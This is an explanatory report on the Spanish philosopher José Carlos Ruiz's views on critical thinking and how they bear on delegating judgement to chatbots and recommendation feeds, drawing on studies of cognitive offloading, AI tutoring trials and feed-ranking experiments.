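# José Carlos Ruiz on artificial intelligence and the delegation of human thinking

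## José Carlos Ruiz and his idea of critical thinking

José Carlos Ruiz, born in Córdoba, Spain, in 1975, is a philosopher and essayist who teaches contemporary philosophy at the University of Córdoba. He writes mostly for general readers. His main subject is critical thinking, which means examining claims, reasons and one's own assumptions before accepting a conclusion. He worries that modern life is making people less able to do this.

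That worry now extends to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a difficult letter may let it do the reasoning and make the decision as well as choose the wording. Ruiz developed most of his ideas before such software became common, when he was thinking about smartphones and social networks, so this report explains his general philosophy before considering how far it applies to chatbots.

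### Career and books

According to the Spanish books magazine Qué Leer, Ruiz studied philosophy in Seville and finished his degree on a scholarship at the Sorbonne in Paris. He then took a doctorate at Córdoba with a thesis on hyperindividualism, an extreme focus on the self as a separate project. He also taught in secondary schools for twenty years, and he calls teaching a craft. BBVA Aprendemos juntos' *José Carlos Ruiz* (2025), the notes to a talk he recorded for an educational series run by the bank BBVA, says he has spent ten years at the university, where he researches critical thinking and the construction of identity.

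Much of his work is outside the university. According to the biography in Planeta's publisher's sheet for his essay *Incompletos* (2023), he has trained companies in critical thinking and advised the schoolbook publishers Santillana and SM. He also has a weekly section called "Más Platón y menos WhatsApp" (More Plato and Less WhatsApp) on Cadena SER, a national radio network. In 2022 he received the Bandera de Andalucía, a regional honour, for social sciences and letters.

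The first of his better-known books, *De Platón a Batman* (From Plato to Batman, 2017), is a manual for bringing up children. *El arte de pensar* (2018) made him well known, and Planeta puts its sales at more than 100,000 copies. A children's version came out in 2019, and Diversion Books published Ezra E. Fitz's English translation of the original, *The Art of Thinking*, in May 2026. Ruiz also wrote two essays on the condition of the individual today, *Filosofía ante el desánimo* (Philosophy in the Face of Discouragement), published in 2021 (Planeta lists both January and June), and *Incompletos* (Incomplete), published in January 2023. His first novel, *Una mujer educada* (An Educated Woman, February 2025), is about a philosophy professor with terminal cancer who spends her last months writing a book to guide her small daughter through life.

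### Critical thinking as a habit of choosing

Ruiz approaches critical thinking through ethics. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice of the English edition of *The Art of Thinking*, he starts from old questions about the good life, such as what pleasure is, whether some decisions are right whatever the context, and how to balance one's own desires against the needs of a community. For him, critical thinking is the rational process by which people reach answers they can live by. He sets this against self-help, and the publisher's description of the book contrasts following someone else's formula with learning to think "critically, contextually, and with confidence". "Contextually" presumably means that a maxim which suits one person's situation may be useless in another's, and that critical thinking includes working out the difference.

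The book draws on Socrates and Plato for maieutics, the practice of helping someone reach an answer by asking the right questions, and on the Stoics for ways of coping with adversity. The two later essays describe the habits of critical thinking more fully. The habits below are Ruiz's, but the working order they appear in is a reconstruction.

In *Incompletos*, Ruiz groups the elements of critical thinking under the name "elegance". Buil Zamorano (2023), reviewing the book for the philosophy journal *Thémata*, explains that Ruiz traces the word to the Latin *eligere*, to choose. An elegant person habitually chooses well in every part of life, after reflecting on how things actually are. Ruiz calls the failure of this habit "mental indigence", a set of symptoms that keeps people from making full use of their capacity to think. He writes that it limits imagination and doubt and cuts off suspicion.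 It also weakens wonder. Plato thought astonishment opened the way to knowledge, whereas the contemporary person Ruiz describes wants to be up to date and to astonish others.

That diagnosis implies that a critical thinker wonders at a thing, doubts what people say about it, suspects the motives involved (including their own), imagines alternatives, and then chooses.

An example, which is not Ruiz's, shows how these fit together. A woman sees a short video of a mountain lake, with a caption saying she has to go there once in her life. Two of her friends have already posted pictures from the shore. She has a free weekend and is about to book a room. With wonder, she would be curious about where the lake is and what gives the water its colour. With doubt, she would check whether it is ever as empty as it looks in the video. With suspicion, she would question her wish to go, since she had no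 such wish an hour ago and may now just want the photograph. With imagination, she would think of other ways to spend the weekend, such as visiting her father, as she had half promised. She may still choose the lake, and on Ruiz's account there would be nothing wrong with that, provided the choice is her own and she could explain it to her father.

Nobody can go through all this before every decision, and Ruiz does not claim that thinking is easy. Jeszka (2022), in *José Carlos Ruiz, Filosofía ante el desánimo*, a review for a Polish journal, reports that he compares it to walking. A small child learns to walk with enormous effort, but the movement later becomes mechanical, and adults notice it again only when a broken leg stops them from walking. Thinking also develops through long practice, and the person doing it barely notices the change. The comparison makes a good case for early training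 and explains how someone could lose the ability without noticing. Its weak point is that walking is useful because it needs no attention once learned, while thinking without attention is close to what Ruiz complains of. His notion of elegance as a habit partly answers this objection, since a habit of stopping to ask is different from a habit of reacting, but the reviews do not show him drawing that distinction.

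### The hypermodern individual

Ruiz gives a historical explanation for why the habit is failing now. He calls the present "hypermodern", a term usually linked with the French philosopher Gilles Lipovetsky, who appears in Ruiz's novel. In a hypermodern society, the features of modern life have intensified rather than been replaced, so there is more speed, more consumption and more individual choice. Ruiz also sees hypermodernity as a stage beyond postmodernity. He argues that postmodern people were already individualists, but their idea of happiness still had a large collective element.

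Hyperindividualism is what remains once the group has gone. In *Incompletos* Ruiz describes it mainly through the way people treat one another, which he calls *otrofagia*, roughly "other-eating". The other person stops being a fellow human being and becomes prey for the ego, interesting only as an "other-for-me". Ruiz contrasts this with a picture of life before globalisation, in which a community educated its members for the *polis*, the shared political life of the Greek city, because it knew that its survival depended on them. Buil Zamorano reads the book as a return on this point to Aristotle's view that virtue and happiness belong together and that both require other people.

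The hyperindividualist still depends on other people. Ruiz remarks that people boast of their individuality and then display it to seek acceptance and likes. Another of his formulas, roughly "to be is to move others emotionally", seems to rework George Berkeley's eighteenth-century dictum that to be is to be perceived. Such a person needs an audience and is therefore easy to lead. Jeszka finds the same idea in *Filosofía ante el desánimo*, where people who feel unfulfilled and estranged let others, above all social media, steer them.

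This also explains how Ruiz can tell his readers to think for themselves and blame their troubles on too much focus on the self without contradicting himself. The two claims are consistent if people learn to think for themselves from others, and do it partly for others' sake, while hyperindividualists take their wishes from the crowd despite their talk of being unique. The woman at the lake would be a mild example.

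Ruiz's main example is happiness. He writes that people once came across it while busy making a decent life for themselves, but now regard it as a natural right and even as a duty they owe themselves. He calls this condition *posfelicidad*, or post-happiness. In the BBVA talk he called the happiness of this century an "instrument of torture" because it comes as a checklist dictated by trends. That describes some holidays and weddings well, but the history behind it is less convincing. Ruiz holds that the idea of happiness changed little over the centuries until recent decades, yet Epicurus found happiness in pleasure and freedom from disturbance, Augustine in God, and Jeremy Bentham in a sum of pleasures and pains. Ruiz's argument requires only the narrower claim that many people now pursue happiness as a private project, under the eyes of others, and with little reflection.

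### Speed and screens

Ruiz blames the loss of reflection on the speed of modern life and the pull of on-screen images. He coined the term *turbotemporalidad* ("turbo-temporality") for this speed. In Jeszka's account, the typical behaviour is compulsively posting photographs from places one has visited, then waiting for likes. Impressions arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. Each prompts a small action, such as a picture or a reply, which brings a small reward, and the person moves on to the next impression without thinking about the last. Ruiz calls the result hyperaction, and in *Incompletos* he concludes that action has won its battle against reflection. He adds that constant novelty weakens memory and sustained attention.

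The screen also selects what people see, which matters more for the later argument about machines. In *Filosofía ante el desánimo* Ruiz writes that people now come to know the world through the frame of a smartphone, and that the frame marks out what ought to interest them. Whatever lies outside it drops from view, including older people who cannot keep up with the technology. In the later *Incompletos* he calls the whole environment the *omnipantalla*, or "omni-screen", where what counts is what goes viral. He says people admire what is elegant but consume what is viral. He puts the idea most compactly in the BBVA talk, where he says that whenever we open the screen without criteria of our own, "it is the screen that shapes our criteria". He therefore advises young people to settle on a code of values before they venture far into the virtual world.

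Ruiz concedes that philosophical thinking is slow and often boring, and that social media exist to spare people boredom. He therefore doesn't expect large numbers of people to take up philosophy.

Ruiz's remarks about memory and attention are factual claims that psychologists can test, but neither Buil Zamorano nor Jeszka mentions an experiment that supports them. Ruiz offers them as a philosopher's observations of everyday life. Both reviewers also sympathise with him, and Jeszka, a Catholic priest, gives some weight to the decline of religious ritual, which may reflect his own interests as much as the book itself. Ruiz's point about selection is stronger because it does not depend on any damage to the brain. A person with no prior idea of what is worth looking at will be guided by whatever appears first on the screen, even with an excellent memory.

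### From algorithms to ChatGPT: the dated record

Ruiz was writing about algorithms more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Filosofía ante el desánimo* (2021), he discussed dating applications, which propose partners by matching a set of traits, as an example of software entering a part of life where chance and mystery used to have a place. The journal *Razón y Fe* pointed out in its notice that the book, despite its title and date, was not a response to the pandemic.

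*Incompletos* went on sale on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. Given how long it takes to edit and print a book, Ruiz must have written nearly all of it without the chatbot in mind. The passages that Buil Zamorano quotes deal with the internet, virality and likes. Neither essay can count as his verdict on generative AI, and applying them to chatbots is an inference, though a natural one.

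Two of Ruiz's appearances in 2025 were about subjects other than artificial intelligence. BBVA Aprendemos juntos lists the subjects of the BBVA talk, released on 10 March, as polarisation, the obsession with happiness and the effects of social networks. In it, Ruiz warned against letting a virtual "avatar" become the centre of one's life. On 11 April, the magazine *Ethic* published an interview with him, *José Carlos Ruiz* (Toro, 2025), under a headline quoting his prediction that the future will favour people who know how to ask good questions. The prediction could apply to chatbots, which answer whatever a user types, but the interview was about his novel and the art of talking to other people, and Socratic questioning had long been part of his teaching.

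ChatGPT does not seem to have changed the direction of Ruiz's thought. In March 2025 he was still contrasting the real self with the virtual one, as he does throughout his 2021 book, and still recommending critical thinking as the remedy. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a list of topics for a 75-minute talk, which leaves out most of what he said, and he has had many other occasions to talk about AI, including his weekly radio section.

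## Handing over judgement to chatbots and algorithms

Judgement here means deciding what to believe or do in a particular case and answering for the decision. It can pass from a person to a machine in two ways. The person may type a question to a chatbot and adopt the reply. Or a recommendation algorithm, a program that chooses and orders what a user sees, usually based on records of past behaviour, may narrow what the person thinks about before any question comes up. Ruiz has spoken about screens that select what people see. The view of chatbots attributed to him here is an inference from what he says about conversation and practice, and he might well dispute parts of it.

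### Asking a chatbot how to answer a friend

Suppose a man missed the funeral of an old friend's mother because of a work trip. The friend writes that she keeps thinking about it and doesn't know what to say to him. He doesn't know what to say either, so he pastes her message into a chatbot and asks for a reply. Two minutes later, he has sent her four warm sentences, including an apology.

The man has handed over judgement as well as wording. Any reply to such a message depends on whether the friend is angry or only sad, whether missing the funeral was a wrong or just bad luck, and whether mentioning the work trip would explain things or make them worse. He could have decided all that himself and asked for help with one clumsy phrase. Instead he asked for "a reply", which left those decisions to software that had only the pasted text to go on. He may not even notice that there was something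 to decide, because the draft didn't include the alternatives.

What he did is understandable, because the message is uncomfortable, the chatbot is quick and polite, and he is afraid of hurting her again. Ruiz's remarks on speed also apply, since someone used to answering every prompt at once will see an unanswered message mostly as a nuisance.

Ruiz's comments in the *Ethic* interview suggest fairly directly what he would say the man has lost. Asked whether the art of conversation was dying out in such a fast society, Ruiz answered that conversation is less an art than a craft. Learning it takes good teachers and, as with any trade, time and practice, as well as other people to talk to. He added that talking with someone involves a shared moment.

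That answer involves two separate losses. The man loses practice, because he has skipped an attempt at something difficult, so the next message of this kind will be no easier for him. He and his friend also lose a shared moment, because she thinks she is hearing from him and for the most part she isn't. This second loss remains even if the reply is excellent and the man's abilities never decline, so no experiment on memory or attention could rule it out.

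None of this commits Ruiz to rejecting chatbots, and his faith in good questions suggests a better way to use them. The man could have asked the chatbot what his friend might want to hear that he would rather not say, thought about the answer, and then written the message himself. On the craft view, that looks like legitimate help. Ruiz would presumably still deny that the chatbot was a partner in conversation, because nobody is there to share the moment.

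People sought help with hard letters long before chatbots. They asked a sister or a priest, or copied from books of model letters, which were much cruder than anything ChatGPT produces. Ruiz's preference for thinking in context over following a formula would also count against model letters. The sister is a better comparison. She may know the friend, the man can ask why she would leave out the work trip, and she has to live with having given the advice. A chatbot will also give reasons when asked, so the difference there is small, but it cannot answer for its advice afterwards. Much then depends on whether the man questions the draft or just sends it.

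### Does the ability fade?

Psychologists call the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work cognitive offloading. Ruiz's comparison of thinking with walking implies that people who stop practising thinking don't just save effort but get worse at it.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab looked for signs of this in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They divided 54 adults from Boston-area universities into three groups, who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity over three sessions. Connectivity between brain regions was strongest in the people writing unaided and weakest in those using ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. Eighteen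 people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote without it showed weaker connectivity than the practised unaided writers.

Only the fourth session bears on lasting decline, and it is weak evidence. It had nine people in each direction, and the comparison group had already written three essays unaided, so the difference may show only that practice helps. Less brain activity is expected when software does part of the work, so lower connectivity is not damage. The participants' failure to quote their essays is more informative, and can be interpreted without a theory of the brain. Most people can repeat something from a text they have just composed, so these participants had probably composed little of their essays themselves.

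For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 office workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of tasks they used it for. The workers reported thinking critically in about three-fifths of these tasks. Those who trusted the AI more to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers also said they spent less effort gathering material and more checking the output and fitting it into their work.

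A survey like this cannot show that trust causes people to think less critically. People may trust the software most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. People who have stopped thinking critically are also not well placed to report it.

A 2026 experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the tool from the effect of how people use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working at Anthropic, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and had not worked significantly faster. Within the AI group, developers who let the assistant write the code did badly, while those who asked it about the underlying ideas did much better. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the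 better scorers may simply have been more curious to begin with. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if Ruiz is right, and it suggests that he would be wrong to blame the software alone.

All three studies concern individuals. A different danger appears when nearly everyone delegates, even if no one becomes less able. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by the economist Daron Acemoglu with Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, models this danger. The Spanish cultural magazine Jot Down introduces the model to its readers in *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?* (2026).

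In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. Each makes the other more useful. People who work to learn about their own case also add a little to the shared knowledge, but they ignore that benefit when deciding how hard to try, because it goes mostly to others. When AI offers accurate advice about the particular case, decisions improve at once, but people have less reason to find things out for themselves, so they add less to the shared knowledge. As that knowledge shrinks, each person's own effort becomes less useful, and people cut it further.

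An example, not from the paper, would be village gardeners who each test tomato varieties against the local frost and discuss the results with their neighbours. With an AI adviser, each of them gets a good tomato this year without the trials, but after some years they have no results to discuss.

The community's general knowledge can decline to nothing, even while its members still receive good personal advice, if the advice is accurate beyond a certain threshold and people's effort responds strongly enough to it. More accurate advice makes people better off up to a point, after which it can make them worse off. Better ways of pooling what people learn help in every case.

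This result comes from a model and doesn't estimate how close any real society is to the threshold. It also assumes that people are the source of new general knowledge, so AI that discovered such knowledge and made it public would weaken the conclusion. The useful part for Ruiz is the by-product, which could explain why the communal education he looks back to would lapse once each person looked after their own interests.

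### Letting a feed choose the news

When someone opens a social network, a program chooses which of many posts to show first. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it and so on, multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, and adds up the results. It then sorts the posts by their totals. Twitter, now X, used a formula like this in the ranking code it published in 2023, which gave a predicted reply many times the weight of a predicted like.

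For example, suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A local reporter has posted that the council plans to cut the bus route the woman's son takes to school. The program gives her an 8 per cent chance of liking the post and a 1 per cent chance of replying, so its score is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18. A stranger has posted an insult to everyone who votes as she does. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking that post and a 4 per cent chance of replying, so its score is 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. The insult goes to the top, although she is four times as likely to like the post about the bus, and she may never scroll down far enough to see the reporter's post.

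She can still analyse the insult as well as she ever could, but she has given up the earlier decision about what deserves her attention this morning, and she did so without asking anyone for anything.

Ruiz has described this kind of influence most clearly with his smartphone frame and his warning about opening the screen without criteria. A more recent remark, about meritocracy, also describes a standard that people hold without having decided to adopt it. In *Juan Carlos Ruiz*, an interview for the news site El Plural whose headline gets his first name wrong, Sánchez (2026) quotes him as saying that meritocracy does not exist but that neoliberalism has slipped the idea past us "con donosura" (with charm).

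People need little persuading to use a feed, because it is already there when the phone lights up and it relieves boredom. It also meets a real need, since nobody can read everything. Newspaper editors narrowed the choice too, sometimes badly, but all of a paper's readers saw the same front page and could complain about it to a named person. Someone using a feed cannot easily find out what her neighbour saw.

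Ruiz warns only about people who bring no criteria of their own to the feed, so he faults the way they use it rather than the feed itself. His remedy, a code of values, only partly addresses the problem he describes. It would help the woman ignore the insult, but she still would not learn about the bus, because she cannot apply her values to something she never sees. If the frame hides things, she also needs another source that she has chosen herself, such as the reporter's own page or a neighbour at the bus stop.

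In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether the order of posts alone can change what people think. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some randomly assigned participants, moved them up for others, and left the order unchanged for comparison groups. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers equate that with roughly three years of change in such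 feelings in the United States.

Two points is a small change for one person, and ten days on one platform cannot show whether the effect lasts. The result is still good evidence that the order of a feed alters people's view of their opponents. But in an earlier experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarisation. Removing the algorithm therefore does little by itself to reduce polarisation, and what an algorithm promotes probably matters more than whether a feed uses one.

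Neither experiment tests Ruiz's own claim that settled criteria are what allow people to resist the screen. Researchers could test it by asking half the participants to write down, before opening the feed, what they wanted to find out, and comparing what the two halves remembered and cared about afterwards.

### Plato's complaint about writing

People have worried about delegating thought since at least Plato's time. In his *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that people who relied on writing would stop exercising their memories and would seem wise without being so. Esfinge (2023), a popular magazine introducing an issue on artificial intelligence, remarks that Plato fortunately ignored his own warning and wrote his dialogues down. If Thamus was wrong about writing, or was right but its benefits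 far outweighed the harm, the same may be true of chatbots.

In *Leyendo a Sadin*, the Spanish blogger Besonías (2026) raises a version of this objection against the French philosopher Éric Sadin, who regards the comfort of machines as a dangerous delegation of human faculties. Besonías grants that every technology ties people down as well as relieving them, as when a driver misses the landscape that a cyclist enjoys. But he considers this trade natural and impossible to give up, and notes that without such relief a thinker from a working-class family might be spending twelve hours a day down a mine instead of publishing essays. He also complains that Sadin reduces people to passive victims. Ruiz sometimes sounds like Sadin when he describes the screen, though his advice makes sense only if people can do something about it.

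The philosopher Andy Clark denies that thinking was ever confined to the head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents count among his beliefs. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the idea to current software. He cites evidence that human players of the board game Go became more inventive after a program beat the best of them. He also thinks people must learn when to trust such tools and when to question them.

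Ruiz could accept much of this, and the case of Otto gives him a reply. Otto wrote the address in the notebook himself because he had accepted it as correct, and he still makes the decision to go to the museum. Clark and Chalmers listed that past acceptance among the features that make the notebook part of his mind, though they were unsure whether it was necessary. The man who missed the funeral had never accepted anything in the chatbot's reply, which gave a view of his friend's feelings and his own fault that he had not formed himself. If he had checked the draft line by line and removed what was untrue, it would have been much more like the notebook. The woman's feed is even less like an extension of her mind, because she did not write the ranking and cannot inspect it.

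Plato's Socrates also complains that a written text, when questioned, only repeats the same words. A chatbot can explain and reword its answers, so in this respect it is closer than a book to the live conversation that Plato preferred. But in a Socratic conversation the learner has to answer questions, while people mostly use chatbots by asking them. The man could ask the software to question him about the funeral before he wrote a word, though he would have to want that when he most wanted to be finished with the message.

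## Education and the thinking people should keep for themselves

A pupil who asks a chatbot for an essay is in much the same position as the man with the difficult message, except that the man's friend needed a reply and nobody needs the essay. A teacher assigns a page on the causes of the Spanish Civil War so that pupils have to decide which causes mattered most, and may notice as they write that two of their reasons conflict. If software writes the page, the pupil does none of this thinking, however good the page is.

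Ruiz's recorded remarks on education are mostly about what people should practise. He is not known to have proposed a ban on chatbots in schools or any other rule for them, so what follows about such rules is inference.

### What Ruiz wants pupils to practise

When Qué Leer asked Ruiz how to encourage reading, he said the first step was to encourage people to write, because the habit of writing is a marvellous way into reading. Schools usually assume that reading leads to writing. Ruiz's suggestion makes sense, though, because someone who has tried and failed to describe a family quarrel will read a novelist's quarrel with more interest. In *Writing to Read* (2011), Steve Graham and Michael Hebert pooled the results of many classroom experiments and found that pupils understood a text better if they wrote about it, and that writing more also improved their reading. Their evidence is about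 comprehension, while Ruiz was talking about the wish to read, which is harder to measure.

If he is right, a pupil who has a chatbot write her essays loses practice in writing and also has less reason to care how other people construct their sentences.

Ruiz has designed courses on visual education and on applied philosophy in the classroom, according to Simon & Schuster's author page. Since he has worked on how pupils look at images, he presumably thinks teachers can do something about screens besides removing them. He also advises young people to settle on a code of values before going far into the virtual world. Applied to chatbots, this suggests a late start followed by guided use. A school could keep the software out of the early stages of a subject and introduce it once pupils know enough to catch a bad answer.

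In the *Ethic* interview, Ruiz describes conversation as a craft, and the teacher's role follows from that. An apprentice learns by trying something in front of a skilled person who corrects the attempt. A teacher who took this seriously would spend less time detecting machine-written homework and more time asking a pupil, face to face, why she put land reform ahead of the army in her list of causes. A pupil who had thought about the order could answer, even if a chatbot had helped her.

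Ruiz also gives education a political task. In his interview with Sánchez, he discusses what education can do about democratic disaffection, or citizens' loss of attachment to democracy. He also denies that meritocracy exists. If that means school marks do not sort people fairly, they are a poor reason for students to learn.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes an adult who pays a child in sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, he has no reason not to cheat if he can get away with it. He gains a reason when he starts to care about what only chess can give him, such as a certain kind of analytical skill. The example isn't about schools, but a pupil who writes only for the mark is like the child who plays only for sweets, and a chatbot gives her an easy way to cheat. Banning chatbots makes cheating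 harder but doesn't make her care about the essay.

### Three trials of AI help

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how pupils perform without a chatbot after practising with one. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat a test with no help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third group had a restricted version that gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer.

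Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher during practice than those with only their books, and pupils with the restricted one scored 127 per cent higher. On the test, the ordinary-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, and the restricted-chatbot group did about as well as the book group. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but the pupils who received them learned no more mathematics than those who used only books.

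The comparison between the two chatbots is imperfect because the ordinary one got the problems right only about half the time, whereas the restricted one had correct solutions supplied by the teachers. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers rather than from having access to answers. The chat records suggest that copying also contributed, since many pupils simply asked for the answer. Those pupils also did not think they had learned less, which fits Ruiz's view that people hardly notice their thinking change. This is a problem for any policy that relies on pupils to judge when they are depending on the software too much.

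Plato's *Meno* shows how a hint differs from an answer. Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how to double the area of a square with sides two feet long. The boy suggests doubling the sides, and Socrates gets him to work out that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine. Socrates draws the diagonal only after both guesses have failed, and leads him to see that a square built on it has the right area. The questions are leading ones, and the boy probably wouldn't have thought of the diagonal on his own. But he has made two guesses and seen why each fails, which he wouldn't have done if Socrates had told him the answer at the start. Even so, Socrates says the boy will need the same questions many times, in different forms, before he really knows.

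Two trials from 2026 reached opposite results. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60 per cent of it. Google DeepMind equates this gain with more than a year of typical progress, though the figure is that high partly because pupils there usually progress slowly. The stronger pupils gained most.

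In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. They compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

The teachers may have made the difference, since they led the sessions in Sierra Leone, and a teacher in the room can stop a pupil who is only collecting answers. But the two groups also differed in age, in what they were studying and in what they would have had without the tutor. A good tutor may add a lot where teaching is scarce and get in the way where students already have lectures, textbooks and office hours. The Turkish trial is the best guide to how help should work because only it compared two forms of help in the same school. Its results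 support making pupils attempt each step before they see it done.

All three results are compatible with what Ruiz says about practice. They are evidence against the claim that AI in the classroom always does harm, but Ruiz has not made that claim.

### Bad work and lost practice

There are two common arguments for not delegating a task to a machine. One is that machines do it badly, so a pupil who relies on a chatbot will hand in mistakes. The other is that doing the task shapes the person, so a pupil who delegates it loses something even if the chatbot makes no mistakes.

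Teachers could use the first argument in 2023, when the chatbot in the Turkish school was getting half its problems wrong. It is now a weak argument in school mathematics, and a school that based its rules on chatbot errors has to rewrite them with each new model. The argument about formation still applies when the software improves. In a 2024 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared doing assignments with ChatGPT to taking a forklift into the weight room. A stronger forklift would be no more use to someone who came to exercise.

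Ruiz's answer about conversation is similar to Chiang's. A craft takes time and practice because the practice changes the person, and he doesn't say there that machines converse badly. Other writers in the Spanish press argue similarly. The German philosopher Wolfram Eilenberger grants that a chatbot imitates everyone's voice perfectly, but he objects in *¿Adiós a Sócrates?* (2023) that it threatens to leave us all as permanent interns instead of making us steadily more independent learners. The linguist Naomi S. Baron says in an interview with Palomino (*Naomi S. Baron*, 2026) that we lose the chance to formulate our own opinions when AI writes for us, which would be true however well it wrote.

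The argument about formation would justify keeping too many tasks. Copying out manuscripts, long division and Latin verse also formed people, and most schools have dropped at least one of these without much regret. The argument is useful only with an account of which tasks form something worth having.

Writing may not be one of the tasks people should keep for themselves. Parolari (2026), in *Gracias, inteligencia artificial*, reports the view of a professor at Williams College in the United States that writing may never have been as necessary for learning to think as people suppose. Parolari is more worried, because a chatbot spares the writer the unpleasant moment when an idea still has no shape, and he suspects that moment was useful. The evidence partly supports both views. In a 2020 review of 56 experiments with schoolchildren, Steve Graham and colleagues found that writing about science,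 social studies or mathematics improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Writing therefore helps, but an effect of that size does not make it indispensable. Socrates wrote nothing and formed his views by defending them aloud. Ruiz values conversation at least as much as writing, so he could accept the professor's view without changing much of his own argument.

His idea of critical thinking as a habit of choosing well suggests a better test. A task is worth keeping if it exercises judgement that the person will later need when nobody else can decide for them. Unlike formatting references, deciding what caused a war passes this test, because it is practice in weighing conflicting reasons. The answer also depends on who is doing the task. A historian who has written fifty summaries of the same events loses little by delegating another, while a pupil writing her first loses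 nearly all the practice it was meant to give her. A rule that allows or forbids "AI summaries" for everyone will therefore be wrong for one of them.

Some tasks are worth keeping because another person will want to know what we think, which has little to do with either argument. In Ruiz's novel, the dying professor, Eva, puts together a book for her daughter from her conversations with her carer and the diaries she has kept since she was nine. Eva has only months to live, so the work can hardly be valuable as practice. A chatbot could give the girl sound advice about guilt and loneliness, possibly sounder than her mother's, but the book matters because she will want to know what her mother thought, and the apology to the friend matters for the same reason.

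### The mathematicians' objection

Mathematicians now face this question in their own work. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The group, which includes Terence Tao, accepts that AI can solve major problems but objects to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They say this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

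For most of the history of mathematics, nobody could settle a famous problem without understanding something new, so a solution was reliable evidence of understanding. Similarly, a decent school essay on the Civil War showed that a pupil had thought about it, because there was no easier way to produce one. AI now lets people produce solutions and essays without doing that thinking, so rewarding the finished work will bring more of it but not necessarily more understanding.

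The complaint is older than current AI. William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the business of mathematicians is to advance human understanding. He thought the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, caused unease mainly because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted it. He also described how, when he was young, he proved a series of striking results about foliations, a topic in geometry, and other mathematicians left the field. They left partly because they thought he was finishing it off and partly because his papers did little to pass on his way of thinking. Later, working on another subject, he put more effort into helping others understand it, and that subject flourished. His early work had the effect on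 a field that the medallists fear from AI companies, but he was a human mathematician and was able to change course.

The medallists have a stake in the matter because they made their names by solving hard problems, but they also know better than most what they learned from trying. Mathematicians as a group can gain understanding by studying a proof that none of them found, just as students understand Euclid without discovering his theorems themselves, and a good explanation from an AI system would help. Ruiz, however, is concerned with the individual, who cannot acquire a habit of choosing by reading about someone else's choices. The declaration supports his view that a correct answer is not the whole point, but it gives him no reason to keep hard problems away from machines.

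### Who asks the questions

According to the headline of the *Ethic* interview, Ruiz predicts that the future will favour people who know how to ask good questions. Taken as a forecast about careers, this is much weaker than what he says about craft. It assumes that machines will supply answers while people remain better at asking questions. Like other arguments that machines do a task badly, it could fail as machines improve.

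Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested this edge in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which experts in language technology judged research proposals without knowing which came from other experts and which from a language model. The judges rated the model's ideas as more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned proposal, and reviewers rated the finished projects. The scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and their lead disappeared. So people did seem better at asking questions worth pursuing. But the model dated from 2024, and AI agents can now pursue a line of research themselves, dropping questions that lead nowhere and trying others, so it would be unwise to plan a child's education around the remaining gap.

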